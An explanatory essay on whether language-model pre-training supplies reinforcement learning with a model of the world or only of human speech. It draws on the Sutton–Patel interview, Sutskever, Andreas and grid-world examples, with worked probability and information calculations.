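# Does pre-training on text give reinforcement learning a model of the world, or only of what people say about it?

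## What pre-training, reinforcement learning and a world model are

Large language models learn in two main stages. In pre-training, a network learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning (RL), it learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Some researchers think pre-training gives the network an implicit model of the world, so that RL needs far less trial and error than it would from scratch. Others think that text records how people describe the world, and that a network trained only on text can predict what people would say but not what will happen. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the first view to Sutton, a founder of RL, who rejected it.

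### Pre-training on text

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. During pre-training, developers run a very large corpus through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Nobody has to label the corpus, because the text itself contains the correct next token. The model at the end of pre-training, before any reinforcement learning, is called the base model.

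Predicting one token at a time is enough to cover whole documents. As Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out, the chain rule of probability splits the probability of a sequence into a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₀, …, xₙ) = p(x₀) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(xₙ | x₀, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training lowers a loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it. If a text reads "The door was locked, so she went back for the key", the loss for "key" is about 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The network can lower its average loss over a whole corpus only by learning many kinds of regularities, including spelling, grammar, authors' habits and how keys are normally used with doors.

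Training scores each prediction against what somebody wrote. If a novelist wrote that a locked door opened without a key, the loss is lower when the network gives "opened" a higher probability, regardless of what a real door would have done. The network's predictions also don't affect what it sees next, because the text is already written.

### Reinforcement learning

In RL an agent acts on an environment and learns from the results. At each step the environment is in some state s. The agent picks an action a according to its policy, written π(a|s), which assigns a probability to each action in each state. The environment answers with a next state s′ and a reward r, a number, and the loop repeats until the episode ends. Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the return as the sum of rewards from a given moment on, each multiplied by a further power of a discount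 factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. The expected return from a state is its value. When the agent sees only part of the state, it has to choose actions using the history of what it has seen and done.

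DoorKey is a small example of this loop from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds that researchers use to test RL algorithms. According to Farama's official documentation, *Door Key*, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. It sees a patch of seven by seven tiles and has five working actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the 8×8 version as a grid divided by a wall into two rooms, with the agent and key in one and the goal in the other. The positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal change at random between episodes, so memorising one route won't work reliably.

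Success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) and failure earns nothing. An agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps gets 0.55. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that neither picking up the key nor unlocking the door earns any reward. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that chance discovery is also slow because few states allow the necessary actions. The pick-up action does something only when the agent stands correctly in front of the key, and the action that opens the door works in a single state, with the key in hand and the door straight ahead. An agent that begins with random moves therefore collects a long run of zeros, which give it no basis for preferring one failed attempt to another.

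The same terms apply to a language model. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The transition is then trivial, because it only appends the token, and everything the network has learned is in its policy. This is a fair description of RL on a mathematics problem, where the model writes a solution and an automatic check of the final answer determines the reward. It fits less well when the model issues commands to a browser or a computer, because the text that follows a command comes from outside the model, which may not be able to predict it.

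### Transition models and planning

A transition model gives the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a, written P(s′|s,a). In DoorKey, it would assign probability 1 to the door opening when the agent toggles it with the key in hand, and to the door staying locked when the agent toggles it empty-handed. The model has to cover foolish actions as well as sensible ones, because an agent can reject an action by thinking ahead only if it can predict the bad result.

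With such a model, and knowledge of the reward R(s,a) for each action, an agent can work out the value of every state before it moves. The calculation rests on a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible next states s′. In a DoorKey grid whose layout the agent knows, value spreads backwards from the goal square to the doorway, then to standing before the door with the key, and then to the key. The agent finds its route by taking the action with the highest total in each state. To save computation, it can instead plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first action of the best plan, and plan again from what it then observes. An agent without a transition model can do neither, and has to toggle the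 door while holding the key at least once in the environment to find out what happens.

Researchers divide RL into two families. Model-based RL learns a transition model, or is given one by its designers, and uses it to plan or to generate simulated experience. Model-free RL learns a policy or a table of values directly from experience. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) reports that learned dynamics improve planning and reduce the amount of experience needed. These gains depend on the model's accuracy, because planning with false predictions can be worse than not planning at all. Zhu warns that accuracy matters most on trajectories unlike those the model learned from.

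### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *BabyAI* (2018), which introduced a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, measures it as the smallest number of episodes, or of expert demonstrations, that an agent needs to succeed at a level at least 99 per cent of the time. On the levels where the paper compared the two methods, RL needed between 2 and 10 times as many episodes as imitation learning needed demonstrations. This gives some indication of how much a learner gains from seeing a competent agent act, but the demonstrations, unlike text from the internet, came from the same task the learner faced.

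Other researchers count steps. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) reports the number of frames an agent sees before it reaches 95 or 99 per cent success. Counting steps can give a different impression of a training run than counting episodes, because a failing agent in a task like DoorKey uses all the steps it is allowed, while a competent one finishes early. A hundred early episodes can therefore contain many times more experience than a hundred late ones. The choice of threshold also matters, because a helpful starting point may raise an agent from zero to 60 per cent success almost at once but do little to speed up its progress from 95 to 99 per cent.

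When people say that pre-training makes RL more sample-efficient, they mean that the network needs fewer steps in the environment. That count excludes the pre-training corpus, and the network may have already processed an enormous amount of text before its first step.

### Senses of "world model"

In RL, "world model" usually means the transition model, often with a predictor of reward attached. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this narrow sense with a broad one, common elsewhere in AI, in which a world model is a general-purpose simulator that can also handle questions about causes and about what would have happened otherwise. Standards of success differ accordingly. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how faithful its generated images look, as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes, while an RL practitioner asks whether it improves performance on the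 task.

Researchers who study the insides of networks often mean something else: a representation of how things stand now. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", give this sense an exact form. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera looks at a living room. The world is the room, and the model is the robot's place on a floor plan. The network contains that model if some simple function can read the robot's place on the plan from the network's internal activations. In symbols,

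φ = g ∘ f ∘ α

where α is the camera's observation of the room, f is the first part of the network, g is the simple read-out, and φ is the map that takes the real room directly to the floor plan. Both routes from room to plan must agree, at least approximately. The word "simple" carries much of the weight, because with a complicated enough read-out almost any network would pass, and the credit would belong to the read-out. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions. A network could meet their definition perfectly and have no idea where the robot will be after it turns left.

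The term "world model" is also used more loosely for a network that has absorbed many facts and relations, such as that Paris is in France or that keys open locks. *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge* (2024) discusses such world knowledge alongside the transition function of RL. Knowing that keys open locks provides much of a transition model of DoorKey, but it does not determine what happens when the agent toggles while standing one square too far to the left.

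In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT that sorts models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table returns memorised answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows how the planets' relative positions change as they orbit. A gravitational simulator can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were heavier. On this scale, the robot vacuum's representation is a map. Planning needs at least a model that moves in response to the agent's own choices, which an orrery does not.

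Much of the disagreement over language models comes from switching between these senses of "world model". Li and colleagues report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. When Sutton denies that language models have a world model, he means that they cannot predict what will happen. Someone who replies that a network's activations encode the position on a game board is pointing to a representation of the present state, so both may be right.

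### What pre-training could supply to RL

In the interview with Patel, Sutton divides an agent into a policy, a value function, a representation of the current state and a transition model. The value function depends on the reward of the particular task. Pre-training might provide any of the other three parts, and each would help a DoorKey agent differently.

One is a policy prior, a tendency to act as people act in similar situations. A language model that reads a description of the grid may favour walking to the key before trying the door. Its early attempts then cluster around sensible routes, so the first success comes sooner and RL has a success to reinforce. The model can do this without predicting what any action will do. Zhu points out that a policy learned from many people's behaviour reflects the mixture of those people, who may not be good at the task. In DoorKey, some of the help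 comes from the task's instruction, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", which gives the order of the steps to any agent that can read.

Pre-training might also supply a transition model, which would let the agent predict that the door will open with the key and stay shut without it. *PriorZero* (2026) describes a system that keeps the transition model separate from the policy prior. A language model reasons in words about which action looks plausible, and the planner uses its preferences only at the root of the search tree, where the agent chooses its next action. Deeper in the tree, the planner uses a separately learned world model to predict what would follow. The designers did not want the language model's judgments of plausibility to interfere with these predictions.

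The remaining candidate is a set of useful internal features. For example, the network might already have an internal quantity that is high when the agent holds the key and low when it does not. This quantity makes learning faster, because what the agent learns about holding the key in one corner of the grid carries over to every other corner, even though the quantity doesn't select actions or predict what happens next. Zhu describes robot controllers such as RT-2 and OpenVLA that start from networks pre-trained on images and text and then learn movements from demonstrations. Their features help them cope with new objects and instructions, but they have no explicit model of how the environment responds to their actions.

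The pre-training objective alone does not determine which of these a network acquires. Zhu shows that if a corpus contains records of actions alternating with their results, next-token prediction trains a policy on the actions and a transition model on the results, using the same loss and the same weights. A sentence like "she turned the key, and the door swung open" provides a little training for both. Zhu adds that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate predictions of what actions do, especially for unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

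Fast learning in DoorKey would be compatible with any of the three. To tell them apart, an experimenter can record which actions the agent favours before it has received any reward, ask it to state the situation that follows a given action, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect "key in hand" from its activations. Changing the rules separates them further. If the door opens only for an agent that has left the key on the floor, a policy prior from ordinary text favours the wrong actions, and a transition model from the same text predicts the wrong result. The feature for holding the key is as useful as before, because the agent still has to distinguish holding the key from not holding it.

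## The view that pre-training gives reinforcement learning useful prior knowledge

People who hold this view argue that a network cannot predict text well unless it models the people and events behind the text. Reinforcement learning can then build on what the network has learned about them, so it needs far fewer attempts than if it started from random behaviour. The reduction in attempts is largely a matter of arithmetic, but whether good prediction requires such a model depends on what networks actually learn.

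### From predicting text to modelling the world

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. In a March 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he disputed the idea that next-token prediction could match human performance but never surpass it. He said that to predict the next token well, a network has to understand the reality that produced it. People act as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and Sutskever argued that a network could deduce these from what people write. A good enough predictor might even estimate what someone with far greater mental ability than any real person would do. He gave no experimental evidence for this and expected it to work only up to a point. If he is right, RL would not have to start from the average competence of the people who wrote the corpus.

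That month he also spoke to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes text as a projection of the world. He says that a network trained to predict text learns a world model, and that as its predictions improve, it represents people, their motives and their situations in finer detail. Nvidia's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes a more careful claim from the same conversation, that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". For a weather report, that process includes the weather, the forecaster and the newspaper's house style, and a network could lower its loss by modelling any of them. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a later conversation with Patel, he described the data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", which means that the network's information about the world comes through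 people.

Sutskever gave Huang the example of a detective novel in which the detective, on the last page, is about to name the culprit. A reader who has followed the clues can predict the name better than one who has not. A predictor that assigns equal probability to six suspects has a loss on the name of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits (a bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm has base 2). One that assigns 95 per cent probability to the right suspect has a loss of 0.07 bits. Sutskever calls this compression. The term is exact because a predictor can serve as a code in which a token with probability p takes up about −log₂ p bits, so a lower average loss means a shorter encoding of the corpus.

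The argument begins with a premise that few people dispute. What people write depends on what they have seen, believe and want, so facts about the world affect the statistics of text. The next step is mathematical. If q is the true distribution of the text and p is the network's, the average loss is

L = H(q) + D(q‖p)

where H(q) is the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face, and D(q‖p) is a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions agree. The best possible predictor therefore gives the right probabilities. Wherever those depend on who committed the murder or whether the door was locked, its predictions depend on the same facts.

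The empirical claim is that a real network, with limited size and training, comes close enough to this optimum, and does so by representing the murder or the door. A network might get nearly the same loss in a simpler way, for example by learning that crime writers seldom choose the most obvious suspect. Working out the crime also lowers the loss very little. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a token supplies at most 16 bits of information early in pre-training and about 3 for most of it. At 3 bits a token, a novel of 100,000 tokens contains 300,000 bits, and solving the murder reduces that by about two and a half bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that describes itself as speculative, argues that the training signal in pre-training is too noisy to pick out very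 fine regularities. But a large corpus contains many novels, court reports and quarrels, and the skill of inferring who did what can lower the loss on many of them.

In a talk at Stanford, Sutskever called prediction "the way you operationalize understanding" (Stanford eCorner, *Inside OpenAI*, 2023). This approach makes understanding measurable, but if "understanding" means only accurate prediction, every accurate predictor understands by definition. That would still leave open whether a network represents an object, such as a door, or only what people say about it.

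The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that critics who say a next-token predictor can contain only statistics about tokens, as some do, confuse the pressure that shaped a system with the mechanism that resulted. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction. The essay cites Anthropic's research on how its language model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude represents features such as the position in the line on helix-shaped curves in six dimensions and compares them by rotation, which is very different from looking up token frequencies. This finding supports the claim that prediction can produce structured internal quantities. But the position in a line is a property of the page, so the finding leaves open whether those quantities include things that the text describes.

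The same essay compares pre-training with predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and so builds a model of the world. This is some reason to think prediction is a powerful way to learn. But an animal's movements change its sensory input, while a pre-training corpus is fixed in advance.

### Models of writers

A narrower claim comes from the MIT researcher behind the scale that runs from look-up tables to simulators. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a language model sometimes infers approximate beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. These inferred states then influence what the model generates, much as a writer's own state influences what the writer puts down. Andreas describes the origin of text as a chain:

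(B, D) ~ p(B, D),  I ~ p(I | B, D),  U ~ p(U | I)

A writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. The model is trained only on utterances, but it can predict them better if it infers the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. The state of the world affects the text only through what writers believe.

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its writers believe one set of propositions, A, others believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them, without labels showing who wrote what. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of writer with 98 per cent accuracy in new articles. When he set the network's initial state to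 its average over articles by A-type writers, it generated A-type text 89 per cent of the time.

The experiment shows that learning to predict text can be enough for a network to form a model of authors, at least when the authors are this simple. But nothing in the articles indicates whether A or B is true, so the network can identify the author almost perfectly and still cannot tell which authors are right.

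His evidence from real text begins with a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and found a single unit whose activation distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. By fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value, they could control the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Sutskever told Huang that this result, which preceded the first GPT model, strongly influenced OpenAI's thinking. It is good evidence that prediction can reveal a reviewer's attitude, but weaker evidence that it can reveal facts about the product, because an annoyed customer may be wrong about why a kettle failed.

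Andreas also discusses a set of questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans designed so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a default prompt, about 38 per cent of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", though the other 42 per cent were still wrong. It fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions. Andreas suggests that the model could partly distinguish true answers from false ones, and answered like the kind of author the prompt implied. If he is right, rewarding correct answers could make the model answer more often like the careful author, which it can already do.

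Andreas argues that teaching a machine language through interaction, as adults teach children over years, would be impractically slow. He suggests that an approximate model of how beliefs, desires and intentions lead to text could make later training in an environment more efficient. He was cautious about the networks of 2022, partly because they do a fixed amount of computation per token, while planning algorithms can search for as long as they need. This objection has less force now that models write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. He also stresses that the experiments found narrow aspects of belief and intention, each useful for a specific task.

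### Why a prior matters to trial and error

Suppose a task consists of ten decisions with eight options each, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) attempts. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of choosing correctly at each decision succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about once in nine attempts.

Even a crude prior helps a great deal. Suppose it rules out only four of the eight options at each decision, and the agent picks at random among the rest. The agent then completes a task of ten decisions about once in a million attempts, a thousand times as often as it would without the prior. Longer tasks require a better prior. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time completes a task of ten decisions about once in nine attempts, but a task of 100 decisions only about once in 4.9 billion. To complete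 the longer task once in nine attempts, it would have to be right about 97.8 per cent of the time.

An agent can also avoid a billion failures without a prior. If the designers reward every correct decision and let the agent continue from there, it needs about eight tries per decision, or 80 in all. This works only if they can already recognise a correct decision. In an essay on the efficiency of RL, Patel mentions two other methods. A curriculum starts with easy problems and makes them harder as the agent improves. Self-play gives the agent an opponent of nearly equal strength, so it wins about half its games even if it starts out weak.

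### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

Patel's essay puts the same point in terms of information. If an agent succeeds with probability p, learning whether an attempt passed or failed gives it on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is largest at p = 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to guess. An agent that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from another failure. In pre-training, by contrast, the text supplies the right answer, which is worth −log₂ p bits and therefore most valuable when the network least expected it.

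Patel's example is the phrase "The sky is". An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 0.00001. Seeing that the next word is "blue" provides 16.6 bits of information. If the network had to guess the word and learned only whether each guess was right, it would gain an average of 0.00018 bits per guess, and would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95 per cent chance of guessing "blue" at least once.

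The success rate also affects how often a problem produces an update in the RL methods that developers commonly use for language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, none is above average and the group produces no update. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts includes both a success and a failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

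| Success rate p | Pass-or-fail reward, bits per attempt (at most) | Seeing the right answer, bits | Chance that 16 attempts include both success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 | 1.6% |

The developers would need groups of almost 1,700 attempts to have an 81 per cent chance of seeing both outcomes at p = 0.001. The averages in the table also don't show how unevenly the information arrives. At p = 0.001, a success provides about 10 bits and a failure about 0.0014, so training gets almost no signal for long stretches and occasionally a large one. When a reader pointed out that H(p) already accounts for the rarity of successes, Patel agreed and said the additional problem was this variance.

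Counting bits can understate how useful RL is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* observes that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be nearly impossible in pre-training. It argues that the few bits from RL all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in text concern incidental wording. In support, it reports that training a model to predict its own successful solutions token by token works less well than RL, even though this training provides a signal on every token.

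The essay nevertheless agrees with Patel that RL needs a strong base model to start from. RL can make small, precise changes to such a model, but it does not provide enough information to teach a language from scratch. Ordinary internet text also contains few examples of an agent carrying out a long task, so developers add "mid-training", a further round of text prediction on material that resembles the target tasks, to raise the success rate before RL begins. Pre-training on ordinary text therefore deserves only part of the credit for the useful prior knowledge, because some of it comes from text that developers selected or made for the purpose.

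### Patel's case for starting from text

In the interview with Sutton, Patel argued that imitating people gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and can then learn from experience. Sutton rejected this because he thinks there can be no prior knowledge without a ground truth for it to be about.

Patel returned to the argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025). He accepts that pre-training teaches a model what a human was likely to say, but thinks it matters more whether this helps the model learn from ground truth afterwards. His evidence is that developers have used RL to train models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write entire working applications. He argues that no one could have trained a model to do these things by RL from scratch, because RL needed a prior from human data to get started.

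The calculations above support him for olympiad problems in ordinary language. A network that starts by producing random tokens would have to learn to read the problem and write a proof from a reward that it would almost never receive. The calculations do not rule out every form of RL from scratch, and AlphaZero became superhuman at Go without human games. But Go has simple rules, a clear winner and an opponent that improves along with the learner, and a written geometry problem does not automatically provide any of these.

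Patel borrows a comparison from Sutskever to argue that text can be necessary even if it is only a temporary source of knowledge. Dastin (2024) reports in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* that Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that pre-training would end because "we have but one internet". The Decoder reports that he likened training data to fossil fuels because both are finite. Patel instead uses the comparison to argue that society could not have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without a cheap and plentiful fuel in between, and that human text might play the same part on the way to systems that learn mainly from experience. The analogy makes this position easy to understand, but it depends on there being no direct route to such systems, which is the point in dispute.

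Patel also thinks that imitation and RL are less different than they appear. He describes next-token prediction as RL with an episode one token long, in which the reward depends on how well the model predicted the actual token. The two are similar in that training adjusts the network after each guess. But in next-token prediction the text is fixed, so the network gets no practice dealing with the results of its own mistakes.

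Even with this prior knowledge, models may still learn inefficiently overall. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel doubted that training had become much more efficient in recent years and attributed much of the progress to broader and better data. The prior may save much trial and error in a particular task while the total amount of data behind it continues to grow.

### Success rates and predictions

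The calculated figures depend only on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose one DoorKey agent relies on a policy prior and another plans with a transition model, but both make the right choice equally often. On average, they would need the same number of attempts to first reach the goal, and their rewards would carry the same amount of information. The calculations therefore show that a policy prior helps RL, but do not by themselves show that the agent has a transition model.

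A transition model would help even an agent with no idea of what people usually do. In the task with ten decisions, an agent that could predict the result of every action and knew what earned the reward could search all 1.07 billion sequences by computation, then make a single real attempt. The model would reduce the experience needed by replacing real attempts with computation, whereas a policy prior does so by making each attempt more likely to succeed.

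Patel's olympiad example cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model writing a proof has no outside environment to predict. Writing a working application is more informative, because compilers and tests can respond in ways the model did not predict. But a model might still succeed by writing the kind of code programmers usually write and correcting it after each failed test.

Patel regards whether to call the prior a "world model" or a "model of humans" as a semantic debate, because he thinks what matters is whether it helps a system start learning from ground truth. His argument does not require a transition model at the outset, since he expects a model of humans to make one easier to learn from experience. This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding where to start RL, because an agent that succeeds once in nine attempts can start learning regardless of what its prior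 is called.

The distinction matters more when the agent must do something people have not done. Written procedures for making aspirin could give a laboratory agent a good policy for that task. A model of how the chemicals react would also help it make a compound that nobody has made. With only the procedures to imitate, the agent would have to discover much of the new synthesis by trial and error.

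## The view that a language model copies what people say about the world

Richard Sutton accepts that language models imitate people well. In the September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that people have a model of the world, but a system does not acquire one by mimicking what they say. His reasons are largely independent, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### Predicting words and predicting events

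Sutton mainly argues that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, they learn from examples of what people did in various situations, and these examples at most suggest that the model should do the same.

Patel replied that anyone can ask a language model how a user is likely to respond and get a prediction. Sutton said this would only be an answer to a question. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction already predicts what comes next, Sutton objected that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to that action.

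This description fits a chatbot in use, but not a base model in training. Pre-training scores the network on every token, so it has to predict both speakers in a conversation, and both the user's commands and the computer's output in the record of a session. When the base model later writes only one side of an exchange, the other side becomes its environment, which it has already practised predicting. Developers who turn a base model into a chatbot commonly train it only on the assistant's turns, so it no longer practises predicting the other side.

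Sutton's objection has some force even for base models. A transcript shows what followed the actions people chose, but it may leave out why they chose them. Suppose support staff offer refunds mainly to customers with a long history of complaints, which the staff can see but the transcripts don't show. A network trained on the transcripts will learn that angry replies tend to follow refunds. It could predict further transcripts very well and still wrongly expect an ordinary customer to respond angrily to a refund. A reinforcement learning agent that offered refunds at random would learn how ordinary customers respond to them.

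Some consequences of actions never appear in text. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton pointed out that someone can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscle movements will produce the word. Javed, his former student and now his co-founder at Oak Lab, added that if he copied Sutton's movements exactly, he would make a different sound. He has to find his own movements by making sounds and listening to them.

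### Whether a prior needs ground truth

Sutton told Patel that prior knowledge is a hint about the truth, so there can be no prior knowledge where there is no truth. In his view, nothing in language modelling defines the right thing to say, because the model has no goal and gets no feedback on whether it chose well. In RL the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check what people have told it against the reward it receives.

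Patel proposed that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton rejected this because predicting tokens does not influence which tokens arrive. He is right that pre-training offers no ground truth about the world, because the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones.

His conclusion needs a further premise, that the truth must be available when the learner acquires the prior. Bayes' rule makes no such demand:

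p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · p(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about the task, p(h) is its prior probability and d is the data that arrives later. The rule works whether p(h) came from evolution, a guess or novels. The source affects how good the prior is, and the ground truth enters through d. When developers train a model with verifiable rewards, its habits from text act as a prior over which answers will pass the check, and failures correct the bad habits. Sutton's argument is therefore sound against a model trained only on text, but much weaker against one later trained with RL.

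The reply applies only to tasks whose results developers can check automatically. Software tests can show that a program returns the right outputs, but no automatic test shows that an apology will be welcome or a business plan will succeed. Developers often use human ratings for such tasks, and those ratings are also what people say about the world.

Sutton sounded more conciliatory in 2026, when he told Sequoia Capital that there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that it and learning "should be friends". He expects the internet to become a less useful source of prior knowledge, because developers will be able to copy a robot that has already learned and let the copy continue learning. He therefore objects to text as the best starting point, but accepts that a learner can start with prior knowledge. His related claim that human knowledge has held AI methods back is about the history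 of the field.

### Surprise and fixed weights

Sutton also complained that events do not surprise a language model in any way that matters. When something unexpected happens, a learner should change so that it predicts better next time, and he said that language models do not.

Patel answered that language models adapt within the context, which is the text they are processing. A model working on a mathematics problem may write out one approach, then switch to another when the first fails. Its weights stay the same, but each new token depends on all the earlier text, so an unexpected result changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

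Suppose a model plays DoorKey with the rule changed so that the door opens only if the key stays on the floor. After reading that the door stayed shut with the key in hand and opened without it, the model can ignore the key for the rest of the context. If the next episode starts with an empty context and no notes, the model will fetch the key again.

Sutton answered in 2026 that language models' "weights never change". Javed accepted that context alters a model's state, but he wants models to change more deeply, as people can. He described people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of the body's position. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet.

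Javed also acknowledged exceptions. As he understands it, the coding tool Cursor updates the models behind two of its features on batches of data from many users. He considers this too coarse for teaching a model one particular thing. Training on a single example tends to damage what the network already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton thinks it can be cured by giving every weight its own learning rate and continually adding new units with random weights. Javed said that one could not simply apply these methods to an existing model, because the network has to start learning how to learn at the beginning of its training. If he is right, today's pre-trained networks are a poor basis for continual learning, but a new network could still learn from text under the new methods.

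Sutton and Javed's underlying reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world contains many other agents, each as complex as the learner, so no learner can model all of it. A learner has to use approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. For example, an assistant cannot know in advance what a particular client likes, however much it has read about clients in general.

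All this also applies to a network with fixed weights that learned everything from a robot's own experience. It is a good argument against freezing models after training, but it has little bearing on whether text taught them anything about the world.

### Mathematics and the empirical world

Patel asked why developers could not extend to other domains the kind of training that had produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computation, much like planning with an existing model, but that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

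Sutton made the distinction more precise in 2026. In Go, programmers know how each move changes the board. In formal mathematics, the proof language Lean determines how each step changes the state of the proof. In both cases, the system is given its transition model. Elsewhere, it would have to learn a model and then plan with it. Sutton said the field had no examples of this, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample.

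Google DeepMind's MuZero learned a model of each Atari game by playing and used that model to search ahead. Javed said that no system had done this with abstractions it had discovered for itself, which is harder to refute than the claim that no system had done it at all. MuZero's model moves forward one action at a time, while a person planning a trip treats the whole flight as a single step.

Sutton's distinction is not an objection to RL where the environment responds, such as when a coding agent runs its program and the program crashes. Training on such results is learning from experience in Sutton's own sense. He and Patel disagree about how much a network has already learned about consequences from pre-training. The empirical world has to be learned, but that does not settle the disagreement, because somebody may have already learned the relevant part and written it down.

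Patel gave an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous, and no individual could reason them all out. Each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton agreed with this account but considered such learning a small addition to trial and error. Even so, the hunters' instructions contain the results of many people's trials, including some that ended badly, so someone who reads them learns about seals as well as about hunters.

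### An octopus and a library

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reach a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict the replies very well, then cuts the cable and takes one islander's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

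Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between the form and what a speaker intends to communicate. Sutton's complaint is different, since a system could fail by their definition and still predict accurately what a bear will do. The octopus in their thought experiment has only the messages of two islanders to learn from, and these may never have mentioned bears. A web corpus contains many accounts of bear attacks and instructions for making spears, so a model trained on it could give useful advice whether or not it understood the question. The thought experiment raises more doubt about situations that nobody has written about, which are also the ones that concern Sutton.

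Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans put forward another view in *Science* in 2025. They want people to see large models as a cultural and social technology instead of as intelligent agents, according to the podcast episode *What if AI is not actually intelligent?*, in which Gopnik discusses the paper. Earlier examples of such technology are writing, printing and libraries, which changed society by helping people share information, even though nobody thinks a library is intelligent.

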